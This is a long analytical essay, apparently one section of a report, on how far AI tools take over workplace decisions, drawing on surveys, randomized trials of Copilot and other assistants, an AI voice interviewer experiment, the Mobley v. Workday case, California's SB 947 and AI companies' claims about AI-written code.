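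These answers are good evidence that companies still need workers, while stories of gradual loss of control require, among other things, that companies stop needing them. The answers are much weaker evidence about whether software is taking over decisions from people. Suppose a company lets software reject job applicants, and the recruiter who used to do this spends the time on interviews instead. The number of employees stays the same and sales per employee may hardly change, but software now makes a choice that a person used to make.

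Executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. US employees who answered the same questions expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. At least one of these groups is wrong, and executives have some record of expecting too much. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents from organizations that use AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next edition, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 14 percent reported such a decline and 39 percent expected one in the coming year.

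Yotzov and colleagues estimate that executives themselves use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and most executives work longer than that. In a typical week, 28 percent don't use AI at all, 41 percent use it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours, and 7 percent for longer. The average is approximate because executives chose a range and the researchers assigned a number of hours to each. Use is rising quickly, however. In the United Kingdom, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, and the share of executives who never use AI at work fell from 45 to 25 percent. The low hours don't rule out influence on large decisions, because an executive could use some of that time to ask whether to close a factory.

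### How surveys ask about autonomy

Tinkoff and colleagues report that in McKinsey's survey, 40 percent of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion say their organization is scaling agents, up from 27 percent the year before. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. "Scaling" is the stage after experimenting and piloting, and an organization counts if it has reached that stage in even one business function. The shares for individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12 percent in information technology, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

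Despite the rise at large organizations, only 37 percent of all respondents said AI had added anything to earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. Companies may need longer to earn back what they spend, or the agents may be doing work of little value. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and even a very small gain would count as "at least some effect."

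McKinsey's questionnaire describes agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". This definition covers what a system can do, and McKinsey did not ask about autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense. A shop would therefore count as using agents whether its clerk must approve every refund or only reads about refunds afterwards.

The survey also calls for some caution. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its 1,719 respondents in 97 countries are not a random sample of the world's businesses. Thirty-six percent work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses. Yotzov and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as a paid internet survey and warn that, in surveys of this type, it can be unclear whether respondents really are executives. The change between the two years is more trustworthy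 than the figures for either year. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same year-on-year pattern among the 552 people who answered both times.

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of them used AI, compared with 56 percent in 2024. People who completed a bank's business course are probably keener on new tools than the average small business owner. Only 18 percent of the users said they had "fully integrated" AI into their core operations. This answer is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI, because a bakery whose chatbot writes all its advertisements and a lender whose software approves its loans might both give it.

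In the same survey, 18 percent chose "agentic AI" and 54 percent chose a separate category for AI features inside existing software. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) gives QuickBooks AI Agents, part of a bookkeeping program, as an example of the second category. So a business owner could have an agent working on her accounts without being among the 18 percent, while someone else with the same program might choose both categories because the product has "agents" in its name. Neither answer would show whether the agent can send a payment without the owner. Only records of the deployments can show how companies restrict the agents they deploy.

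### From firms to hours

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems, since workers know what they did last week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly tracker based on a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and the tools assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to their figures in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In late 2024 the shares were about 28 and 4 percent.

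Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week, among other things, on how many workdays they used it (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). To estimate time saved, they ask how many additional hours the same work would have taken without the tools (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026). By this measure, generative AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours. This estimate is less reliable than the one for hours assisted, because people are not very good at imagining how long a task would have taken otherwise.

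The table applies all these percentages to the same 1,000 hypothetical US workers, who each work 40 hours a week, or 40,000 hours in total. The calculations are the author's own and combine executives' answers from November 2025 with workers' answers from spring 2026, so the results are only rough estimates.

| What is counted | Out of 1,000 workers | Who or what drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
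| People whose employer uses some form of AI | 780 | People whose employer uses none |
| People whose employer uses language models | 540 | People whose employer uses only other AI, such as robots |
| People who used generative AI for work last week | 392 | People whose colleagues use it but who don't |
| Assisted hours, as full-time jobs | 63 | The hours in which users worked without it |
| Hours saved, as full-time jobs | 22 | Assisted hours that the work would have taken anyway |

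The 63 jobs are equivalent to 2,520 assisted hours a week, or about 6.4 hours for each of the 392 users. Someone who reads only that 78 percent of the workforce is at a company with AI could easily overestimate this use by a factor of twelve. The people who use AI are not necessarily a subset of those at companies with AI, because some employees use chatbots without their employer's knowledge and may work for firms that report no AI.

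Use is also spread thinly across occupations. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher find that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half of workers use it in only 40 percent of occupations and for less than 3 percent of job tasks. For nearly every task, then, most of the people who do it still do it without AI. It is reassuring that, at least for now, an employer who wanted to stop using these tools would usually have staff who know how to work without them.

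Yet the 6.3 percent measures assistance, and delegation could be much smaller or larger. For example, purchasing managers at two companies might each spend an hour choosing among three bids for a $200,000 contract. The first has a chatbot summarize the bids, checks the summaries against the originals and picks a supplier. The second asks the chatbot which bid is best and signs with that supplier without reading the bids. Both would report one assisted hour, although only the second left the choice to the AI system.

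The 6.3 percent figure is not an upper limit on delegation, even though some assisted hours involve none, because the economists count people's working hours. An agent that resets a company's prices overnight adds nothing to the total, however many choices it makes. But if an employee spends 20 minutes each morning asking a chatbot to explain the new prices, that time is counted. As agents need less supervision, the number of choices they make could rise while the number of hours they assist falls.

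The Census Bureau could also ask whether, in the last two weeks, any software set a price, made a payment or rejected an applicant without a person approving it, and whether anyone reversed such a decision. Asking every two weeks would show whether each was becoming more or less common. Executives might not know, but a rise in "do not know" answers would be informative too.

These surveys show that people take part in most of the work that involves AI. They do not show who sets the goals or chooses among the options, whether anyone stops or reverses an AI system's choices, or how much is at stake in those choices.

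## Office and support assistants tested in randomized trials

Workers can greatly misjudge how much time AI saves them, and estimates such as Bick and colleagues' 2.2 percent of work hours rely on their guesses. In a laboratory experiment by Microsoft (2024), 147 freelancers did office tasks such as finding information in email and catching up on a missed meeting. Those with the company's Copilot assistant finished 29 percent faster, with no significant difference in accuracy. They believed it had saved them 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12 minutes.

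Laboratory experiments have a different weakness, because the experimenter picks tasks that suit the tool and tells people to use it, while office workers have to find out for themselves where it helps. Randomized field experiments avoid both weaknesses. The largest one on office work also tested Copilot.

### Two hours less email

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. It can summarize a long email thread, draft a reply, point out messages that need an answer, or write up a video meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of them got Copilot. The firms kept to this assignment for six months and let workers choose whether to use the tool.

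The economists measured work habits from the logs of Microsoft's programs. For example, an email session begins when someone opens a message and ends once 15 minutes pass without another. Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email.

In the latest revision of the paper, workers given access to Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a 12 percent reduction. Those who used it spent 2 fewer hours, a 17 percent reduction.

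A comparison of 1,000 workers given access to Copilot with 1,000 in the comparison group shows how the two figures are related. The first group spends 1,400 fewer hours a week on email in total. The published figures imply that the share of workers using Copilot was about 70 percentage points higher in this group (author's arithmetic), so it has about 700 more users. If Copilot saves time only for people who use it, those 700 account for all 1,400 hours, or about 2 hours each. The calculation uses the difference between the groups because some workers in the comparison group also got Copilot licences.

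The estimated saving depends heavily on who counts as a user. In the May 2025 version, Dillon and colleagues reported that users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent, although the effect of access, 1.3 hours, was nearly the same as in the other version. They counted people as users only if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. By that definition, the share of users was only about 36 percentage points higher in the group with access, so the calculation attributes the whole saving to far fewer people. Someone who opened Copilot one week in three probably saved some time too, in which case 3.6 hours is too high. The 2-hour figure is safer and equals 5 percent of a 40-hour week.

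Use was uneven even though these firms had volunteered to be early adopters. According to the May version, the average worker with access used Copilot in 41 percent of the weeks, and one in ten never used it. Firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 percent of weeks. A worker's employer predicted use better than anything else the economists could measure, including how much time the worker had previously spent on email, meetings and documents. They suspect that training or management practices explain this but had no data on either. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher also found large differences in use among people who do very similar work.

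### Why meetings stayed the same

Apart from the time savings, Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did. In the May version, there was some evidence that regular users finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster, but they did not write significantly more of them. They used Copilot most often in video meetings but spent as much time in meetings as before.

The economists explain this by distinguishing habits that people control alone from work that needs coordination. A worker can decide on her own to read a summary instead of a thread of 40 emails. But she needs the agreement of everyone who attends a weekly meeting to shorten it, and her manager's agreement to pass part of her job to someone else.

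This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. An average can stay the same when individual firms change in opposite directions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier sample from the same project, found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose. It suggests that automatic notes make meetings more useful, so some people may hold more of them. If so, the tool did change meetings at some firms, and coordination was less of an obstacle than it appears from the average.

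Workers with more close colleagues who had Copilot didn't behave very differently from the rest. Dillon and colleagues conclude that larger changes require an effort by the whole organization. But Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences at the time, and the median worker with access had only one close colleague who also had it. Hardly anyone in the experiment was on a team where everyone used Copilot. A trial that gave it to whole, randomly chosen departments would test this conclusion much better.

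If the economists are right, the changes people made with Copilot in those six months are easy to undo. A worker who loses access goes back to reading the thread herself. A reorganization in which a department laid off its assistants or divided up its responsibilities differently would be harder to undo, but this experiment found no sign of one.

Microsoft was closely involved in the study. Its marketing team recruited the firms, its products supplied the data, and three of the four authors worked for it. The company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns, but the authors had full discretion over the results. It is somewhat reassuring that they published several findings that do little to help sell Copilot, such as the lack of change in meetings. Microsoft was more enthusiastic in its *AI Data Drop*, an article about a randomized study of Copilot, where it wrote that AI is "starting to liberate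 people from email". At the rate Dillon and colleagues measured, a typical user would still spend almost ten hours a week on email.

### Suggested replies for support staff

The best-known study of AI assistance in a real job examined an even older tool. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. A language model followed each conversation and suggested replies that only the support worker could see. The worker could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

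The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers still waiting. This staggered rollout was not a randomized trial, because managers decided who got the tool first. If managers had started with teams that were about to improve anyway, the study would overstate the benefit. The economists checked for such differences, but such a check is less convincing than random assignment.

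Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The gains went mainly to new and less skilled workers, who became faster and did better work. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. One explanation is that the model was trained on the conversations of successful workers, so its suggestions gave beginners methods that the best workers already used. The best workers may also have sent suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

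Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also recorded how often workers took the model's advice. On average, they followed about 38 percent of its suggestions. That figure is a poor measure of how far the model's judgement replaced the workers' own, because it includes cases where a worker was about to type the same answer anyway.

When the software broke down, workers who had been using it kept some of their improvement, so they seem to have learned from it. In the model by Athey and colleagues, employees put less effort into finding the answer themselves when the AI system is better. But these support workers became more capable of working alone, perhaps because they had a customer waiting and had to read each suggestion before sending it. The breakdowns were short and the tool was fairly weak, so the result may not hold for people who work for years with a system that is nearly always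 right.

Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often, so more cases ended with the support worker. If authority moved at all, some of it moved from managers to the workers they supervised. The company still decided what customers were entitled to.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Unlike support workers, who mostly look for a known answer, product developers have to choose among untried ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on this kind of work in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. In 2024 they ran one-day online workshops in which 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, packaging or ways of selling in their own parts of the business. They randomly assigned each employee to work alone or in a pair of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4.

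Experts then scored the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So people working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 moves an average proposal to about the 64th percentile. People working alone also finished about 16 percent sooner with AI.

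Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. This difference nearly disappeared among people who used AI, a smaller finding but a more interesting one for the question of who decides. The chatbot may have given each person the knowledge a colleague from the other specialty would have brought, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest, or it may have drawn everyone toward the kind of proposal the model tends to write. Many participants kept most of the sentences it gave them, which fits both explanations.

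The participants had the final say over what they submitted, and managers would still have had to approve any actual product. But if one model wrote much of the text for all the proposals, it would influence which options the managers saw. Park raised this concern. The influence may well be good for the company, since the experts preferred the proposals made with AI. However, nobody committed money to a product based on these workshops, so the experiment can't show how closely people would have read the chatbot's text if they had been about to spend $10 million on it.

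### No change in pay or hours in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard examined whether chatbots had changed people's jobs. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and customer-support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers and employers chose whether to use chatbots, so this was not an experiment. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time between users and non-users, and between workplaces that did and did not encourage use.

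The Danish study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, a result that Dillon and colleagues consider consistent with their own. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users reported saving around 3 percent of their working time, roughly an hour in a 37-hour Danish working week, and most said they spent it on other work.

These results are consistent with each other. An employer has little reason to change a worker's pay or contract because she saves an hour a week, especially if the employer doesn't know about it. The hour is also spread over many small tasks, so saving it doesn't make a position unnecessary. But we can learn little from pay, hours or the number of employees about whether people or chatbots make the decisions. For example, a teacher could let a chatbot decide which essays pass and still work the same hours for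 the same salary.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8 percent of workers said chatbots had created new tasks for them, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Checking is one of the tasks people would need to keep to retain real authority, but teachers who check their pupils' use of AI don't necessarily check their own use of it.

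The surveys ended in 2024, too early to rule out slower changes. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, still describes the effect of new technologies on the quality of American jobs as largely unclear, although about half of workers reported using AI in January 2026.

### Agents and clinical warnings

The assistants in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, except for the support tool, which was older. They could draft, summarize and suggest, but generally could not carry out a task over several steps. People kept most of the decisions partly because the tools were limited in this way. The same is true of much related research, including trials with civil servants and with small-business owners in Kenya, and three experiments in which software developers completed an average of 26 percent more tasks with an assistant, according to MIT Sloan.

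Randomized trials of agents outside software are still rare. In one of the larger ones, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people recruited online to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could send messages, edit the text and generate images in a shared workspace. This makes the person a collaborator on Feng and colleagues' scale.

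People who worked with an AI agent produced 60 percent more advertisements per person than people who worked with another person. But one person with an agent made only about 80 percent as many advertisements as two people did together (author's arithmetic). Teams with an agent wrote better text, and human teams chose better images. When Ju and Aral ran the advertisements online, the two kinds performed about equally well.

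The researchers also logged every message and edit to see how the division of labour changed. People with an agent spent more of their effort telling it what to produce and did about 20 percent less direct editing of text. This suggests that they delegated slightly more of the execution, but they could still have been choosing the message and the audience. The stakes were also low, because the participants were making advertisements for a think tank and had no job at risk if the advertisements failed.

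*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring whose judgement prevailed, and in a setting with higher stakes. It examines AI Consult, a tool used in Nairobi clinics by Penda Health, a company that runs 15 clinics. This was a quality improvement study, which is less strict than a formal clinical trial, and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in it. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red indicates a possible safety problem, and the clinician must look at the warning but can disagree with it.

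The researchers compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The model assessed the notes in both groups, but only clinicians with the tool saw the results. About 40 percent of visits without the tool ended with a red signal still in place, compared with about 20 percent of visits with it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

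The hidden signals show what clinicians would have done without advice, so the researchers could estimate how often the advice changed the outcome. Counting accepted warnings would not have shown this, because clinicians fix some problems without being told. Clinicians with the tool still ended about one visit in five against the model's advice, so they did not follow it automatically. Part of the drop may also have come from clinicians learning to prevent red signals, either by treating patients better or by writing fuller notes.

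### Time saved and choices made

The Nairobi study is unusual, since most trials record only time, output and quality.

With Copilot's email tools, for example, the same time saving could come from two different habits. Suppose two managers each receive 60 messages a day, and Copilot marks 20 as needing a reply. The first manager skims all 60, answers 25, and saves time because Copilot drafts her replies. The second opens only the 20 marked messages and misses one from an engineer who is worried about a supplier. Both might spend 2 fewer hours a week on email, but the second has let Copilot's marks determine whose concerns reach him, and he may not think of this as a decision.

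Dillon and colleagues could not tell from Microsoft's logs how common managers like the second one are, because they could not see the content of anyone's work. Such managers may be rare, since workers used Copilot irregularly and the savings were modest. Researchers could estimate how common they are by hiding the marks from a random half of managers for a week and comparing which messages each half leaves unanswered, much as Korom and colleagues hid the signals from some clinicians.

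In these studies, employers set the goals and workers chose among options, which were often text or suggestions from a model. Workers could freely reject what the model offered, and the support staff and clinicians often did. Most individual choices had minor stakes, though some in the clinics could affect a patient's health.

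## Job interviews conducted by an AI voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. An AI agent interviewed applicants by phone, and human recruiters decided whom to hire. The agent took over a whole stage of hiring, whereas in the earlier trials of office assistants, a person still did each task with a language model's help.

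The agent used one program to turn the applicant's speech into text, a language model to write the next question, and a third program to read it aloud. It worked from the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as commuting, career goals and past jobs. Like them, it could adapt its follow-up questions to the answers. It began each call by telling applicants that it was an AI system and that a human would make the hiring decision.

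### More offers and more people who stayed

The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible for an interview. Of these, 40,103 were randomly assigned to the agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining eligible applicants could choose between the two.

Out of every 1,000 applicants assigned to a recruiter, 87 got a job offer, 56 started the job and 46 were still there a month later. Out of every 1,000 assigned to the agent, the numbers were 97, 66 and 54, or 12, 18 and 17 percent higher. Few of the company's recruiters had predicted this, and 61 percent of those surveyed expected the agent's interviews to be of lower quality.

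The additional hires don't seem to have been worse. Among people who accepted an offer, 60 percent of those the agent had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of the others. In a 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of new hires.

The reason offers rose is less clear. Jabarian and Henkel think the agent collected more relevant information. But recruiters who interviewed applicants also judged them, while the agent's interviews were judged by recruiters who had not taken part. People may be more generous when they judge a conversation somebody else conducted. A third group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated these explanations.

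(Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company in August 2025, after the study was complete. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the company had no role in the analysis.)

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI agent. The scheduling page offered the agent "at your convenience" and a human only when a recruiter was free, so this figure is weaker evidence of a preference for AI interviewers than it seems. Applicants who chose the agent also scored slightly lower on the company's language and analytical tests. *Choice as Signal*, a follow-up paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, models what happens if employers notice this. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that weaker applicants then end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

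### How much the interviewer decides

Recruiters reviewing the agent's interviews had the recordings, transcripts and standardized test results. They scored each interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to make an offer. The agent made no recommendation, so it influenced decisions through the evidence it gathered.

The agent covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters cut about 25 percent of their interviews short because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. Only about 7 percent of the agent's interviews ended this way (author's arithmetic). In these interviews the agent came closest to rejecting an applicant, because applicants had to complete the interview before taking the test and needed the test to get an offer. Another 5 percent of the agent's interviews ended because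 the applicant refused to talk to an AI system, and 7 percent because the system failed.

Jabarian and Henkel estimated that, among people who applied in person, interview scores predicted job offers less strongly when the agent had done the interview than when a recruiter had. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a recruiter's interview, but only about a 7-point higher chance after the agent's. The language test predicted offers somewhat more strongly when the agent had done the interview. Recruiters apparently trusted the agent's evidence less than their own and relied more on the language test, in which the agent had no part.

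The recruiters kept some real authority over hiring, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, because they could listen to the recording and compare it with an independent test. If they had received only a score, the agent would have had far more influence over who got hired.

A recruiter who reviews a recorded interview can't learn the answer to a question that nobody asked. Suppose an applicant has an eight-month gap in her work history because she was caring for her father. If the interviewer moves on to her typing speed without asking about the gap, the recruiter has to judge how likely she is to quit without knowing the reason for it. Even if he decides carefully, the interviewer's choice of question could have settled the outcome.

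*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that an agent can converse fluently and still ask irrelevant questions or favour a communication style unrelated to the job. A recruiter might catch an irrelevant question on the recording, but would have more trouble noticing that thousands of interviews all favoured the same way of talking.

The experiment doesn't show how many hiring decisions depended on the interviewer. Offers rose by a net 10 or so per 1,000 applicants, which could mean that 10 people gained an offer because the agent interviewed them and nobody lost one, or that 40 gained one and 30 lost one. To find out, researchers could have both the agent and a recruiter interview the same applicants, give each interview to a different reviewer, and count how often the decisions differ. They would also need pairs of human interviews for comparison,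 since two recruiters would often disagree anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers applied their own standards. Recruiters who made more offers after their own interviews also made more after the agent's, with a correlation of 0.87, although differences between regions and job openings could explain part of this. Among people who applied online and were hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the agent and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The longer time may reflect a backlog more than careful reading, because it includes any time the interview waited to be reviewed.

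All of this evidence comes from short, structured interviews for entry-level jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the current technology is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

### Rejection before anyone reads the file

The company also used software to score people who applied online. They first received an "engagement score", with points for things like having a valid phone number, opening the company's messages and answering yes to them. The company did not contact anyone below a certain threshold. This simple points system was far less capable than the voice agent, but it could end an application without any person looking at it.

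*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, distinguishes three ways to divide a hiring decision. The AI system can make suggestions to a human who decides, screen applicants before a human chooses among those who pass, or decide alone. In the second arrangement, a human makes every hire, but the AI system rejects many applicants on its own.

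Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants for a job are qualified. A screener that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, the middle of the three error rates in that survey, would reject 60 qualified people. The recruiter may judge the remaining applicants carefully and still never learn about those 60. The people she hires might do well, which would give her no reason to suspect a problem.

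Ranking can have the same effect without any formal rejection. If software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter only has time to read the top 50, the other 450 applicants have no chance. A score can also sway a recruiter's judgment of the applications she does read. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which recruiters changed their assessments when they could see an AI system's scores.

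Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to screen job applicants, and researchers test how models behave in that role. *AgentFairBench* (2026) instructs a model to act as an automated hiring screener and gives it an applicant's name and profile. The model answers yes or no to advancing the applicant to an interview and gives a score from 0 to 100. Each decision is a separate request with no earlier conversation, so a researcher can change only the name and see whether the answer changes.

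One version of the test also lets the model request more information. This better reflects a screener that an employer might sensibly use, since a model limited to yes or no has to reject or advance someone whose CV is unclear. Tests like this measure what a model would do if it could reject applicants, but not how many employers let it do so or whether their recruiters ever look at the applications it rejected.

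### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case about automated screening concerns who makes these rejections. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday, but not the employers that use its recruiting platform, after those employers had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, by his count. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, he and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools evaluated, ranked and sometimes automatically rejected applicants, putting protected groups at a disadvantage.

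Workday denies this. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Customers may well have the formal right to overrule every ranking, as Workday's answer implies, but to learn who decides in practice, the court would need to know how far down the list recruiters read and how often they advance someone the software ranked low. Some employers can switch the screening features on or off, according to a case summary by Midpage, so the answer may differ between employers.

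In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday* proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to sign up to join. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she treated the sorting and ranking of applicants as a unified policy and found that the rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), a law firm on Mobley's side.

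In the latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to have the amended complaint dismissed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She allowed claims under California law even from people who live and applied for jobs outside California, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate or how much they decide.

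The case is at best indirect evidence about language models. Mobley first complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so the rejections behind that complaint came from older software. The law firm Duane Morris describes the tools only as "AI and machine learning". AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, reports that the court added Workday's HiredScore features to the case in July 2025, but it is unclear whether any of them uses a language model.

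Black Enterprise, citing court filings, reports that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI to recruit or screen applicants. That can't be true of all employers if the Census Bureau is right that only about a quarter of businesses use AI for anything. The figure may be more accurate for large companies, which receive most of the applications.

### Legal limits on firing and hiring

California has limited automated employment decisions, but mainly for people who already have a job. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 1, 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. The law's definition of such a system, quoted in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, covers not just language models but any software whose score, classification or recommendation helps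 or replaces human judgement and materially affects people.

A manager could satisfy the ban on relying "solely" on software by signing whatever the system proposed. But under a second rule, an employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a human corroborate the result, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer can't use a result the reviewer can't corroborate. For example, software might flag a worker as chronically absent when her file shows she was on protected leave.

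This comes close to requiring that the reviewer be informed, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software and give her a human contact, which makes a careless review easier to challenge. The word "primarily" is the weak point, because a manager who dismisses 40 people from a software-generated list of 60 may sincerely believe he relied on his own judgement.

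The law may affect many managers. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* repeats a figure from the trade publication HR Dive that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide which employees to cut. The figure doesn't measure how many of them left the choice to the AI system.

SB 947 does not cover hiring. A broader bill with the same nickname would have, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Other California rules give applicants some protection. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* notes that since October 2025, employers in the state may not use automated systems to discriminate against applicants or employees on protected grounds. But this ban doesn't require a person to read an applicant's file, and an applicant who never learns why she was rejected will struggle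 to prove discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for selecting applicants, and for deciding on promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. It requires employers to have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee these systems. The duties for employment systems have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the Act's high-risk rules don't require European employers to have anyone look at the applications their software rejects.

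In the Philippine experiment, the company set the goal, the agent chose the follow-up questions, and recruiters decided whom to hire. Recruiters could discount the agent's interviews, and partly did. The job paid about $280 to $435 a month. Where software screens applicants first, the employer still sets the goal, but the software rejects some applicants, and those rejections stand unless someone reviews them.

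## AI companies' claims about how much of their own work AI does

If AI systems are taking over decisions anywhere, the companies that build them are a likely place to see it early, because they can use new models before customers can and their staff know the tools well. They also sell the tools, so they benefit when people believe the tools do a great deal. Their best-known claims are about code.

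### Who wrote the code

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later put the figure at 50 percent, then 75 percent. The share rose more steeply at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

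| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code from AI | Over 25 percent in October 2024, later 50 and then 75 percent | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80 percent in May 2026 |
| What the company counts | "New code" | Lines merged into production |
| How it attributes a line to AI | Not explained with the figures | Internal records, which miss some of Claude's lines |
| Who approves the code | Engineers | Engineers review code, and a separate Claude reviewer checks each change |
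| Published outside check | None known | None known |

Anthropic's figure of 80 percent depends a good deal on what the company counts. Its leaders have also put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Some of the lines not credited to Claude are generated automatically by other programs, so the remaining 20 percent doesn't measure what people typed. Google's statements don't give this kind of detail, so Google could be counting half a line that an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool in the same way as a whole file that an agent wrote alone. Outsiders can't tell whether 75 percent at Google means more or less AI work than 80 percent at Anthropic.

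METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, came closest to an outside check when it studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which includes counts of lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program that others can review before they are added). But METR was estimating how fast Anthropic's models improve, not auditing the 80 percent figure.

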